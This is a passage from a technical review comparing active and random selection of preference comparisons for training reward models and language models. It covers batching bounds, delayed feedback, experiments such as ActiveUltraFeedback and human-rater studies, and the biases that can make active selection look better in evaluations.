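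2. It discards pairs on which all the reward models in an ensemble favour the same clip, and ranks the rest by the gap between the highest and lowest predicted probability. Predictions of 40%, 55% and 80% give a gap of 40 points. Predictions of 51%, 90% and 95% have a similar gap, but DUO drops that pair because the models agree on the winner.
3. It clusters the top pairs by the predicted difference in reward at each moment of the clips, and asks about the pair nearest the centre of each cluster. The number of clusters depends on the data, so a batch can be smaller than planned.

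The third step would need changing for language models. A clip gives a sequence of reward differences, but most reward models give a text one score, so each pair has only one difference. Clustering on that number would group a legal question with a recipe if their score gaps matched. It would be better to cluster on features from the reward model's last layer.

Feng and colleagues tested DUO on seven simulated robot tasks, using a program to supply the preferences. DUO beat five other methods on most of the tasks. One of those methods, which also favours recent behaviour, did slightly better than DUO on a running task, and again when the simulated rater made random mistakes. On a door-opening task all the methods ended up level, but DUO used only about 2,760 comparisons while the others used nearly their whole budget.

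In the only test with a person, one user answered 150 questions for DUO and 150 for an earlier method, PEBBLE, to teach a four-legged robot to stand and wave a leg. The DUO-trained robot succeeded in all ten trials, while the PEBBLE-trained one hardly stood up. The user already knew the task, and one user's results can't show how well the method would work for others.

### How few batches are enough

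*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) combines batches with randomised exploration. The algorithm estimates the reward weights, then repeatedly draws random weights near the estimate and trains an agent to do well under them. The draws vary most in the directions where the estimate is least certain, so the agents try behaviour that could correct the estimate. The algorithm pairs each new agent's behaviour with a reference agent's but does not ask a rater about the pair yet.

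It stops collecting once labels on all the waiting pairs would multiply the determinant by more than 1 + C, where the developer sets C. It then builds a batch one comparison at a time, as in the example with P, Q and R, and can stop early if a few comparisons reach the same determinant as the whole set. Choosing comparisons this way achieves at least 63% of the best possible information gain. Raters can answer the whole batch in parallel.

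Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove that the number of batches over T rounds is at most

(D / ln(1 + C)) × ln(1 + cT)

where D is the number of features and c depends on the size of the features and the prior. With D = 10, C = 1 and c = 1, 10,000 rounds need at most 133 batches, averaging at least 75 rounds each. A million rounds need at most 199, averaging about 5,000. Batches can grow because the thousandth label changes the estimate much less than the tenth. A developer can apply the same idea by starting with small batches and enlarging them later.

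In this theory, batching only slightly raises the bound on regret, the total loss from behaving less well than the best agent. The bound grows with √(1 + C). Raising C from 1 to 3 halves the limit on the number of batches and multiplies the regret bound by about 1.4.

In the worst case, keeping regret on the order of √T still takes a number of labels proportional to T, so the theorem doesn't guarantee fewer labels. It also assumes Bradley-Terry raters and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested the algorithm on balancing a simulated pole on a cart, with preferences computed from the true reward. Choosing comparisons by D-optimal design gave the best performance with far fewer labels than the other versions, but a result on such a simple task is weak evidence about language models.

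### Choosing a batch size

Suppose a developer buys 5,000 labels from a team that produces 500 a day, and each batch adds a day for retraining and generating new outputs.

| Batch size | Updates | Total time | Share of days without labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 60 days | 83% |
| 500 | 10 | 20 days | 50% |
| 2,500 | 2 | 12 days | 17% |
| 5,000 | 1 | 11 days | 9% |

Increasing the batch size from 100 to 500 saves 40 days, but increasing it from 2,500 to 5,000 saves one day and removes the only chance to use earlier answers to choose comparisons.

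The experiments with DUO give some idea of how helpful more frequent updates are. On a walking task, Feng and colleagues spread the other methods' questions over a longer part of training without increasing the budget, and all of them improved, though DUO still performed best. Doubling DUO's planned batch size made little difference to its final performance, perhaps because its clustering step removed many of the extra comparisons.

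Developers can avoid the idle days by sending the next batch before all the answers to the last one arrive. They must then choose comparisons without the pending answers, but they can count the pending comparisons in the information matrix as if the answers had arrived. Otherwise the same question would keep its high score and be sent out again. The algorithm in *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) counts pending comparisons this way.

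### Bounds from bandits with delayed feedback

Research on bandits, where a learner repeatedly chooses between options, limits how much there is to lose by choosing before earlier answers arrive. In *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (2026), regret is at most on the order of

√(nT log(KT)) + the largest mean delay

for n features, T rounds and K options. Delay is measured in rounds. With 10 features and 10,000 rounds, √(nT) is 316, leaving out the logarithm and constants, and a mean delay of 200 rounds adds 200. After a million rounds, the first figure is 3,162 and the delay still adds only 200.

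A few very late answers can make the mean delay misleading. *Biased Dueling Bandits with Stochastic Delayed Feedback* (Yi, Kang and Li, 2024) cites advertising data in which about half the responses arrived within a day but 13% took two weeks. Another version of the 2026 bound uses the median delay instead of the mean, but multiplies the first term by about 1.4. So a developer doesn't need to delay training until the slowest raters answer.

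These results concern numerical outcomes. *Delayed Feedback in Generalised Linear Bandits Revisited* (2022) extends the additive penalty to a family of models that includes logistic ones, for which earlier algorithms had a multiplicative penalty. For Bradley-Terry comparisons, Wang and colleagues prove only a multiplicative bound, which grows with M/ρ, where M is the longest time the learner waits for an answer and ρ is the probability that the answer arrives by then. If the learner waits at most 200 rounds and 80% of answers arrive in that time, the factor is 250. This factor may reflect the method of proof more than the real effect of delay, since the 2022 paper removed a similar one through sharper analysis.

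Missing answers can also bias the estimates if the system counts them as votes. In the setting Yi and colleagues study, it records a pending answer as zero, the same as a vote for the second option. Suppose raters prefer the first option in 60 of 100 comparisons, and 80% of answers have arrived. The first option then has 48 recorded wins, and the second appears to have 52. Wang and colleagues correct this by dividing the first option's wins by 0.8, which restores the count to 60.

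A labelling system that records which answers are pending can leave them out, which gives 48 wins to 32, again 60%. But in Wang and colleagues' simulations, leaving pending answers out and filling them in with the model's own predictions both did worse than their correction. Bias doesn't obviously explain why leaving them out did worse, because the delay in their artificial data didn't depend on which option won.

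Leaving out pending answers is less safe with real raters. Yi and colleagues suggest that people may hesitate longer over near-ties. If so, the first answers to arrive will mostly be for clear comparisons, and a reward model retrained too early will learn little about the close ones.

None of these bounds accounts for labels on outputs that the language model no longer writes. The easiest way to reduce the number of such labels is to keep the queue short. If raters judge 500 comparisons a day and the developer has queued 1,500, a new comparison waits three days. If the developer instead sends 500 each morning, each one waits at most a day after it is sent, and the developer can rescore the unsent comparisons whenever the reward model changes.

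## Active against random selection in experiments

In a fair test of active selection, two methods use the same pool of comparisons, number of labels and training, and differ only in the rule that picks the comparisons. Results from such tests conflict. Zhao and Jun's rule beat random selection on stored labels from Anthropic's crowdworkers, but ADPO's choice of comparisons brought no visible gain, and on PRISM, actively choosing only the comparisons did worse than random selection. A 2026 experiment in which an AI rater supplied every label showed a much larger gain.

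### Choosing two answers out of thirty

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) took about 60,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback preference dataset and had 30 open language models answer each one. The models came from 12 families and ranged from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. Each prompt has 435 possible pairs of answers but gets only one comparison, so the selection rule decides which answers to compare but not which prompts to use.

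The pipeline handles 64 prompts at a time:

1. An ensemble of 20 small output heads predicts a score for every answer. The heads share one fixed body, a reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 project.
2. The average of the 20 predictions, plus or minus once or twice their spread, gives a plausible range for each answer's score.
3. The selection rule picks two answers.
4. The AI rater, a large Qwen 3 model, scores answers from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction-following. The one with the higher average wins.
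5. The heads retrain on the labels collected so far.

Four of the rules don't use the ensemble. Random selection picks two answers at random. The UltraFeedback rule has the rater score four random answers, then pairs the best with one of the other three. MaxMin has the rater score all 30 and pairs the best with the worst. DeltaQwen always pairs the answers of two Qwen 3 models, one with 32 billion parameters and one with 0.6 billion, and labels the larger model's answer as better without using a rater.

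Three rules come from research on dueling bandits:

- InfoMax picks the pair whose preference probability has the widest plausible range.
- Double Thompson sampling (DTS) draws a random score for each answer from its plausible range and takes the highest, then draws again to find a second strong answer.
- MaxMinLCB picks the answer with the best worst-case chance against any rival, then the rival most likely to beat it.

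The last two rules are new, and both are designed to pair answers that differ greatly in quality. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) picks the answer that scores highest on the first draw and the one that scores lowest on the second. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest gap between the top of one answer's plausible range and the bottom of the other's.

Suppose answer A's score could be anywhere from 4 to 5, B's from 1 to 4.5 and C's from 2 to 3. InfoMax compares B with C, because B's chance of beating C could be from 12% to 92%. DeltaUCB compares A with B, because the gap between their scores could be as large as 4. DRTS nearly always picks A first, then either B or C.

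### What the rules achieved

Melikidze and colleagues used each rule's dataset to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter language model by direct preference optimisation and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows the gain over the starting model in points out of 100. GSM8K tests school mathematics and IFEval tests exact instruction-following. In AlpacaEval 2, an AI rater compares the model's answers with another model's. RewardBench 2 measures how well a reward model picks the better answer.

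| Rule | GSM8K | IFEval | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of the four | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.4 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 7.7 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 3.7 | −0.1 | 3.9 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| MaxMin | 2.2 | −1.6 | 15.0 | 28.9 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| DeltaQwen | 5.5 | 4.7 | 13.0 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| InfoMax | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| DTS | 1.1 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
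| MaxMinLCB | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| DRTS | 5.5 | 5.0 | 14.3 | 25.9 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.0 | 2.5 | 13.7 | 28.1 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

Fine-tuning gains were more than twice as large with DRTS and DeltaUCB as with random selection. InfoMax, the rule that selects most directly for uncertainty, did worse than random selection, as did the two rules designed to find the best answers. On three other sets of prompts, DRTS and DeltaUCB again beat random selection, by 4.7 to 6.8 points on average.

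The claim about saving labels comes from training on parts of each dataset. In fine-tuning by direct preference optimisation, models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB did better than models trained on 60,000 pairs from random selection, the UltraFeedback rule or the bandit rules. But reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on the complete original dataset.

More than four-fifths of DRTS's advantage over random selection comes from AlpacaEval 2 and TruthfulQA. The advantage in reward modelling is less certain. When Melikidze and colleagues reran the two new rules with five random seeds, the average fine-tuning gains were 11.4 and 10.1 points, still far above random selection's 4.6. The reward-model gains fell to 27.7 and 28.2, about the same as random selection's 27.8. The repeats may have used settings tuned for fine-tuning, which would put reward modelling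 at a disadvantage.

It is also unclear how much the new labels contributed. DeltaQwen had the best fine-tuning result and used no labels. The ensemble's body had already learned from a very large preference dataset, and the one-sixth figure doesn't count those labels. The nine rules also don't include an obvious baseline, which is to pair the answers that the ready-made reward model scores highest and lowest, with no further training.

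Changing the training algorithm raised scores under random selection more than changing the selection rule did. With SimPO, an alternative to direct preference optimisation, random selection gained 16.6 points, DeltaUCB 17.5 and DRTS 18.1. Repeated SimPO runs varied by about 1.5 points, so the differences between these rules could be chance. With a third algorithm, IPO, random selection gained 12.3 points, DeltaUCB 12.6 and DRTS 15.8. The new rules still reached their best scores with fewer labels than the others. DeltaQwen did worse than random selection with both SimPO and IPO.

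The AI rater agreed with AlpacaEval's human judgements only 62.7% of the time. It was also one of the 30 models, so it sometimes scored its own answers. People might find large gaps easier to judge than the AI rater did, but nobody has repeated the experiment with people.

### Why large gaps might help

The two answers in a DRTS pair differed by an average of 2.8 points on the AI rater's five-point scale, compared with 1.0 for random pairs, 0.5 for InfoMax and 0.3 for DTS. InfoMax kept choosing small, older models because their erratic quality was hard to predict. DTS found excellent answers but paired them with each other.

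Ranking pairs by information gain would normally put one with an obvious winner near the bottom. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that such pairs help because their labels contain less noise. This fits the earlier result that clear comparisons can be more useful than near-ties when raters err mainly on near-ties.

The way the language model learns suggests a second reason. Information gain measures what a label teaches the reward model, but in this experiment the label then trains a different model. In direct preference optimisation, the language model's own implied score difference for a pair is

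λ × [ ln(π(A) / π₀(A)) − ln(π(B) / π₀(B)) ]

Here π(A) is the probability that the model now gives to output A, π₀(A) is the probability that the starting model gave it, and λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Before training, π and π₀ are equal, so the difference is zero for every pair. The language model starts out treating even an obvious comparison as a tie, and each label pushes it with a force of 0.5. If raters choose the better output with probability p, the average push towards that output is

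0.5p − 0.5(1 − p) = p − 0.5

The average push is 0.45 when p is 95% and 0.05 when p is 55%. Early in training, a label on the clear pair therefore moves the model in the right direction nine times as strongly as a label on the 55% pair, even though it gives the reward model almost no new information.

Near-ties also aren't always the best choice under information theory, because the information matrix gives more weight to large feature differences too. Suppose outputs differ only in one feature with a weight of 1, so the feature difference equals the score difference d. The information about the weight is then p(1 − p)d², which is 0.06 when d is 0.5, peaks at 0.44 when d is about 2.4 (a fairly clear comparison) and falls to 0.09 when d is 6. Near-ties are the most informative only among pairs whose features differ by similar amounts.

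Training only on obvious pairs can hurt a reward model more, because it must also rank answers of similar quality. Random selection did well at reward modelling, and Melikidze and colleagues suggest this is because variety matters more there than the size of the gap between answers. DeltaQwen's pairs had an average gap of 1.6 points, but they always came from the same two models and produced by far the worst reward model.

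The rules also need a pool that includes bad answers. DRTS gained 11.2 points with all 30 models, 9.0 with only the five largest and five smallest, and 1.7 with only the 15 largest. In an ordinary RLHF round, one language model writes all the outputs, so they will probably differ less in quality than the answers in this pool.

### When one model writes every output

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) use that ordinary arrangement in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They trained four language models with up to 7 billion parameters on the models' own outputs, using prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. Reward models and versions of GPT-5 supplied the labels. The active method first chose the prompts on which the language model's outputs were least predictable, then the pairs of outputs with the largest difference in implied score.

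The active method had no consistent advantage over random selection. When a strong reward model supplied the labels, the trained Qwen3-1.7B model beat its starting version 50% to 60% of the time under both methods. When GPT-5-mini supplied the labels, the active method did worse than random selection. The active method also took about 20 times as long for each cycle of choosing comparisons and updating the model.

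Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern model's own outputs already make good training material, so a random sample is informative enough. The test with the 15 largest models points to another possibility. Oh and colleagues' active rule also looks for large gaps, but there may be few real ones among a single model's outputs, and the rule estimates them with the same language model that is being trained.

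Active selection did help one weak model, Gemma-2B. Training on random pairs about harmlessness lowered its average accuracy on standard tests by 9.6 or 12.4 points, depending on which reward model supplied the labels, while training on actively selected pairs barely changed it. The random runs had standard deviations of 14 to 16 points because a few of them collapsed. The stronger models showed much smaller differences. Oh and colleagues tested only one active method, so their result doesn't rule out gains from a better one.

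In *ActiveDPO* (2025), models trained on actively selected comparisons produced outputs with higher rewards than models trained on random selections, across several language models and datasets. The method selected 50 comparisons in each round, all between newly written outputs for which the original dataset had no human labels. A competing active method did well with a Gemma model but worse than random selection with Llama-2, so a gain on one language model may not carry over to another.

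Results are also hard to combine because researchers implement the same idea in opposite ways. Oh and colleagues choose the pairs with the largest differences in implied score, while a baseline in *CoAct* (2026) chooses the pairs with the least certain preference. Both papers credit their rule to the same 2024 work by Muldrew and others. A developer who reads that "active preference learning" failed or succeeded has to check which pairs were selected.

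Selecting difficult items has worked better where answers are right or wrong. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) trained reward models that check each step of a solution. It compared 256,000 actively selected examples with 256,000 random ones from a pool of over a million, with labels from the same source. The selected examples gave clearly better results on ProcessBench, a test of finding faulty steps. Even a difficult step has a correct label, but a preference comparison may be difficult because the two responses are equally good.

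### Active selection with human labels

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) tested five ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, using comparisons between pairs of short clips of simulated robots and mazes. Each method had an active version, which chose comparisons by information gain, and a version that chose them at random. Every run started with 8 labels and collected 60 more.

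Simulated raters labeled the comparisons in the main tests and got roughly 5% to 15% of them wrong. The table shows how much the active version improved predictions over the whole run, averaged over 12 tasks.

| Way of estimating uncertainty | Active minus random | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five models | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation (a bell curve around the best-fitting model) | 0.04 | 0.011 |
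| Sampling many versions of the last layer | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF, the new method | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout (switching off random parts of the network) | −0.02 | 0.825 |

PreferenceEKF tracks uncertainty in 200 directions instead of across every parameter of the network. Its active version beat the active ensemble by 0.05 and its own random version by only 0.01. So PreferenceEKF did better with random comparisons than the ensemble did with selected ones, and improving the reward model helped more than selecting comparisons. When the researchers selected by disagreement or entropy instead of information gain, the active versions of the two strongest methods did no better than the random versions.

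When Zhou and Biyik then used stored labels from crowdsourced raters, none of the five active versions beat its random counterpart. The researchers think this is probably because the labels mix many people's preferences, while each method is designed to learn a single set.

The experiment doesn't separate that explanation from ordinary rater error. All five methods also predicted the human labels poorly, which left little room for active and random selection to differ. Human labels don't always remove the gain from active selection, since Zhao and Jun found one on crowdworkers' comparisons of text. But in this study, three methods had clear gains with simulated raters and none with people, so gains in simulation may not carry over to human raters.

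Better predictions didn't reliably lead to better behaviour either. When the researchers used the actively trained reward models from the simulated tests to train robots, all the robots performed about equally well.

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, tested whether results with simulated raters carry over to people. They taught a simulated walker to stand, walk and run. In the human condition, fifty people judged each pair of clips, and the majority answer became the label. The simulated rater always preferred the clip with the higher score under a hand-written reward. They chose comparisons by ensemble disagreement in both conditions, so the study has no random-selection arm.

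Scores below are relative to a walker trained directly on the hand-written reward, which scores 1.

| Stage and source of labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first round, people | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| After the first round, simulated rater | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| After the last round, people | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| After the last round, simulated rater | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

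Metcalf and colleagues conclude that comparisons became harder for people as the walker improved, because both clips were close to the target behaviour. If so, experiments with simulated raters will overstate the benefit of active selection late in training, when it keeps choosing such pairs.

Their data on agreement complicates this. Agreement between raters rose during training, from a kappa of about 0.1 to 0.45, and the researchers suggest elsewhere that choosing became easier. With 50 votes per pair, independent errors should also mostly cancel out. Perhaps people agreed on something other than what the hand-written reward measures. The walker trained to walk using human labels ran instead, with both feet leaving the ground. The final scores also come from the reward that produced the simulated labels, so they favour the simulated rater whenever people want something slightly different.

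In another test, the researchers kept only 100 of the first round's comparisons. Keeping those with the most agreement between people gave scores of 0.55 for standing and 0.56 for walking, compared with 0.66 and 0.87 for a random 100. For running, the high-agreement set scored 1.08 and the random set 1.01, which is within the normal variation. Keeping those with the least agreement gave the worst results on all three tasks. So clear comparisons aren't always the best training data, even though large gaps worked well for fine-tuning language models.

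### When preferences break the assumptions

Simulations can show which properties of human raters cause problems, because the researcher can add them one at a time. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, did this for moral choices, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney. A program simulated each person and answered up to 50 comparisons. The researchers compared random questions with uncertainty sampling and with BALD, the information-gain method described earlier. They measured how many of 1,000 new choices the fitted model predicted correctly, and averaged the results over 50 simulated people.

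| Assumption broken | BALD still beat random selection | The gain shrank or disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences stay the same | 5 features, usually within 20 questions of the change | 10 features, especially after a late or drastic change |
| The model can represent the preferences | Few interactions between features, or few missing features | Many missing features, or people who follow if-then rules about a few features |
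| Noise is limited: random error in each answer | Even with a lot of noise | Not in these tests |
| Noise is limited: the person's priorities vary between questions | Only with a little noise | With more noise |

Changes in a rater's preferences hurt active selection because it uses earlier answers to choose each question. If a person stops caring about waiting time after 20 questions, the method still chooses new questions based on those outdated answers. Random questions don't depend on earlier answers, so they keep covering every feature. With 10 features, the active methods sometimes did worse than random selection for the rest of the test. A rater who forgets a guideline could cause the same problem.

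When the model can't represent a person's preferences, the most informative question according to the model may not be informative at all. Suppose someone prefers patients under 50 but otherwise doesn't care about age. If the model assigns a fixed value to each year of age, active selection will keep choosing questions to measure a value that doesn't exist.

The two kinds of noise have different effects because one grows with the contrast between the options. Keswani and colleagues model varying priorities by redrawing the weights before each answer. If x is the vector of feature differences, D is the number of features and σ sets the amount of noise, the resulting error in the score difference has a standard deviation of

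σ × (length of x) / √D

Doubling every feature difference doubles this error. Selecting by information gain normally favours large contrasts because they make errors in the estimated weights easier to detect, but here the rater's error grows just as fast and cancels the advantage. Large contrasts remain useful when random error is added after the person has weighed the options, because that error stays the same size.

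Real people show at least some of this instability. Keswani and colleagues cite a kidney-allocation study in which participants returned for ten sessions. On certain repeated comparisons, 10% to 18% of answers differed from the participant's usual choice, and many participants' priorities shifted between sessions. But the simulations used random weights and abstract features, so they can't show how much of the gain would remain with those participants.

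### Flaws that favour active selection

Active methods have settings that random selection lacks, and tuning them gives these methods extra chances to get a lucky result. Melikidze and colleagues searched 12 combinations of ensemble settings for each active rule and chose the best by its test results. If all 12 were equally good and differed only by chance, the best would still be expected to score about 1.6 standard deviations above the average. For DRTS, the reward-model score varied by 2.5 points between seeds, so tuning alone could add about 4 points, which is more than the 3.4-point advantage reported for DRTS over random selection. Running the chosen settings again with new seeds removes this bias, and in the five-seed repeats the DRTS score fell to the level of random selection.

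Most studies count labels and ignore rater time, so they don't show how much longer harder comparisons take. If an active method needs 3,500 labels where random selection needs 5,000, but each takes four and a half minutes instead of three, raters work for 262.5 hours instead of 250. Rules that choose large gaps may save time as well as labels, since an obvious winner should be quick to spot. The language-model experiments above can't show whether active selection saves rater time, because either programs supplied the labels or the researchers reported no rating times.

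Computing costs matter less when people do the rating. Melikidze and colleagues used about 600 hours of processor time to write 30 answers to each prompt, or 36 seconds per prompt, and three minutes of a person's time would usually cost more. *ActiveDPO* makes the same argument for its extra calculations. Computing time matters more if raters are paid to wait while the method chooses the next questions.

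A test set can also favour active selection if it resembles the comparisons that active selection chose. Suppose half of a developer's prompts are about mathematics and half about law, and active selection spends most of its budget on mathematics. The resulting reward model is right on 80% of mathematics comparisons and 60% of legal ones, while random selection produces a model that is right on 75% and 70%. If the developer takes the test set from the actively selected comparisons, and 80% of it is mathematics, active selection scores 76% and random selection 74%. On the developer's actual mix of prompts, active selection scores 70% and random selection 72.5%. Drawing the test set at random before selection begins avoids this problem.

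Using the same rater for training and testing causes a similar bias, because the trained model can learn that rater's quirks and score highly for them. Oh and colleagues saw an extreme case in language models trained with a weak reward model. The same reward model rated some of them above their starting versions more than 90% of the time, while their accuracy on standard tests fell by over 10 points.
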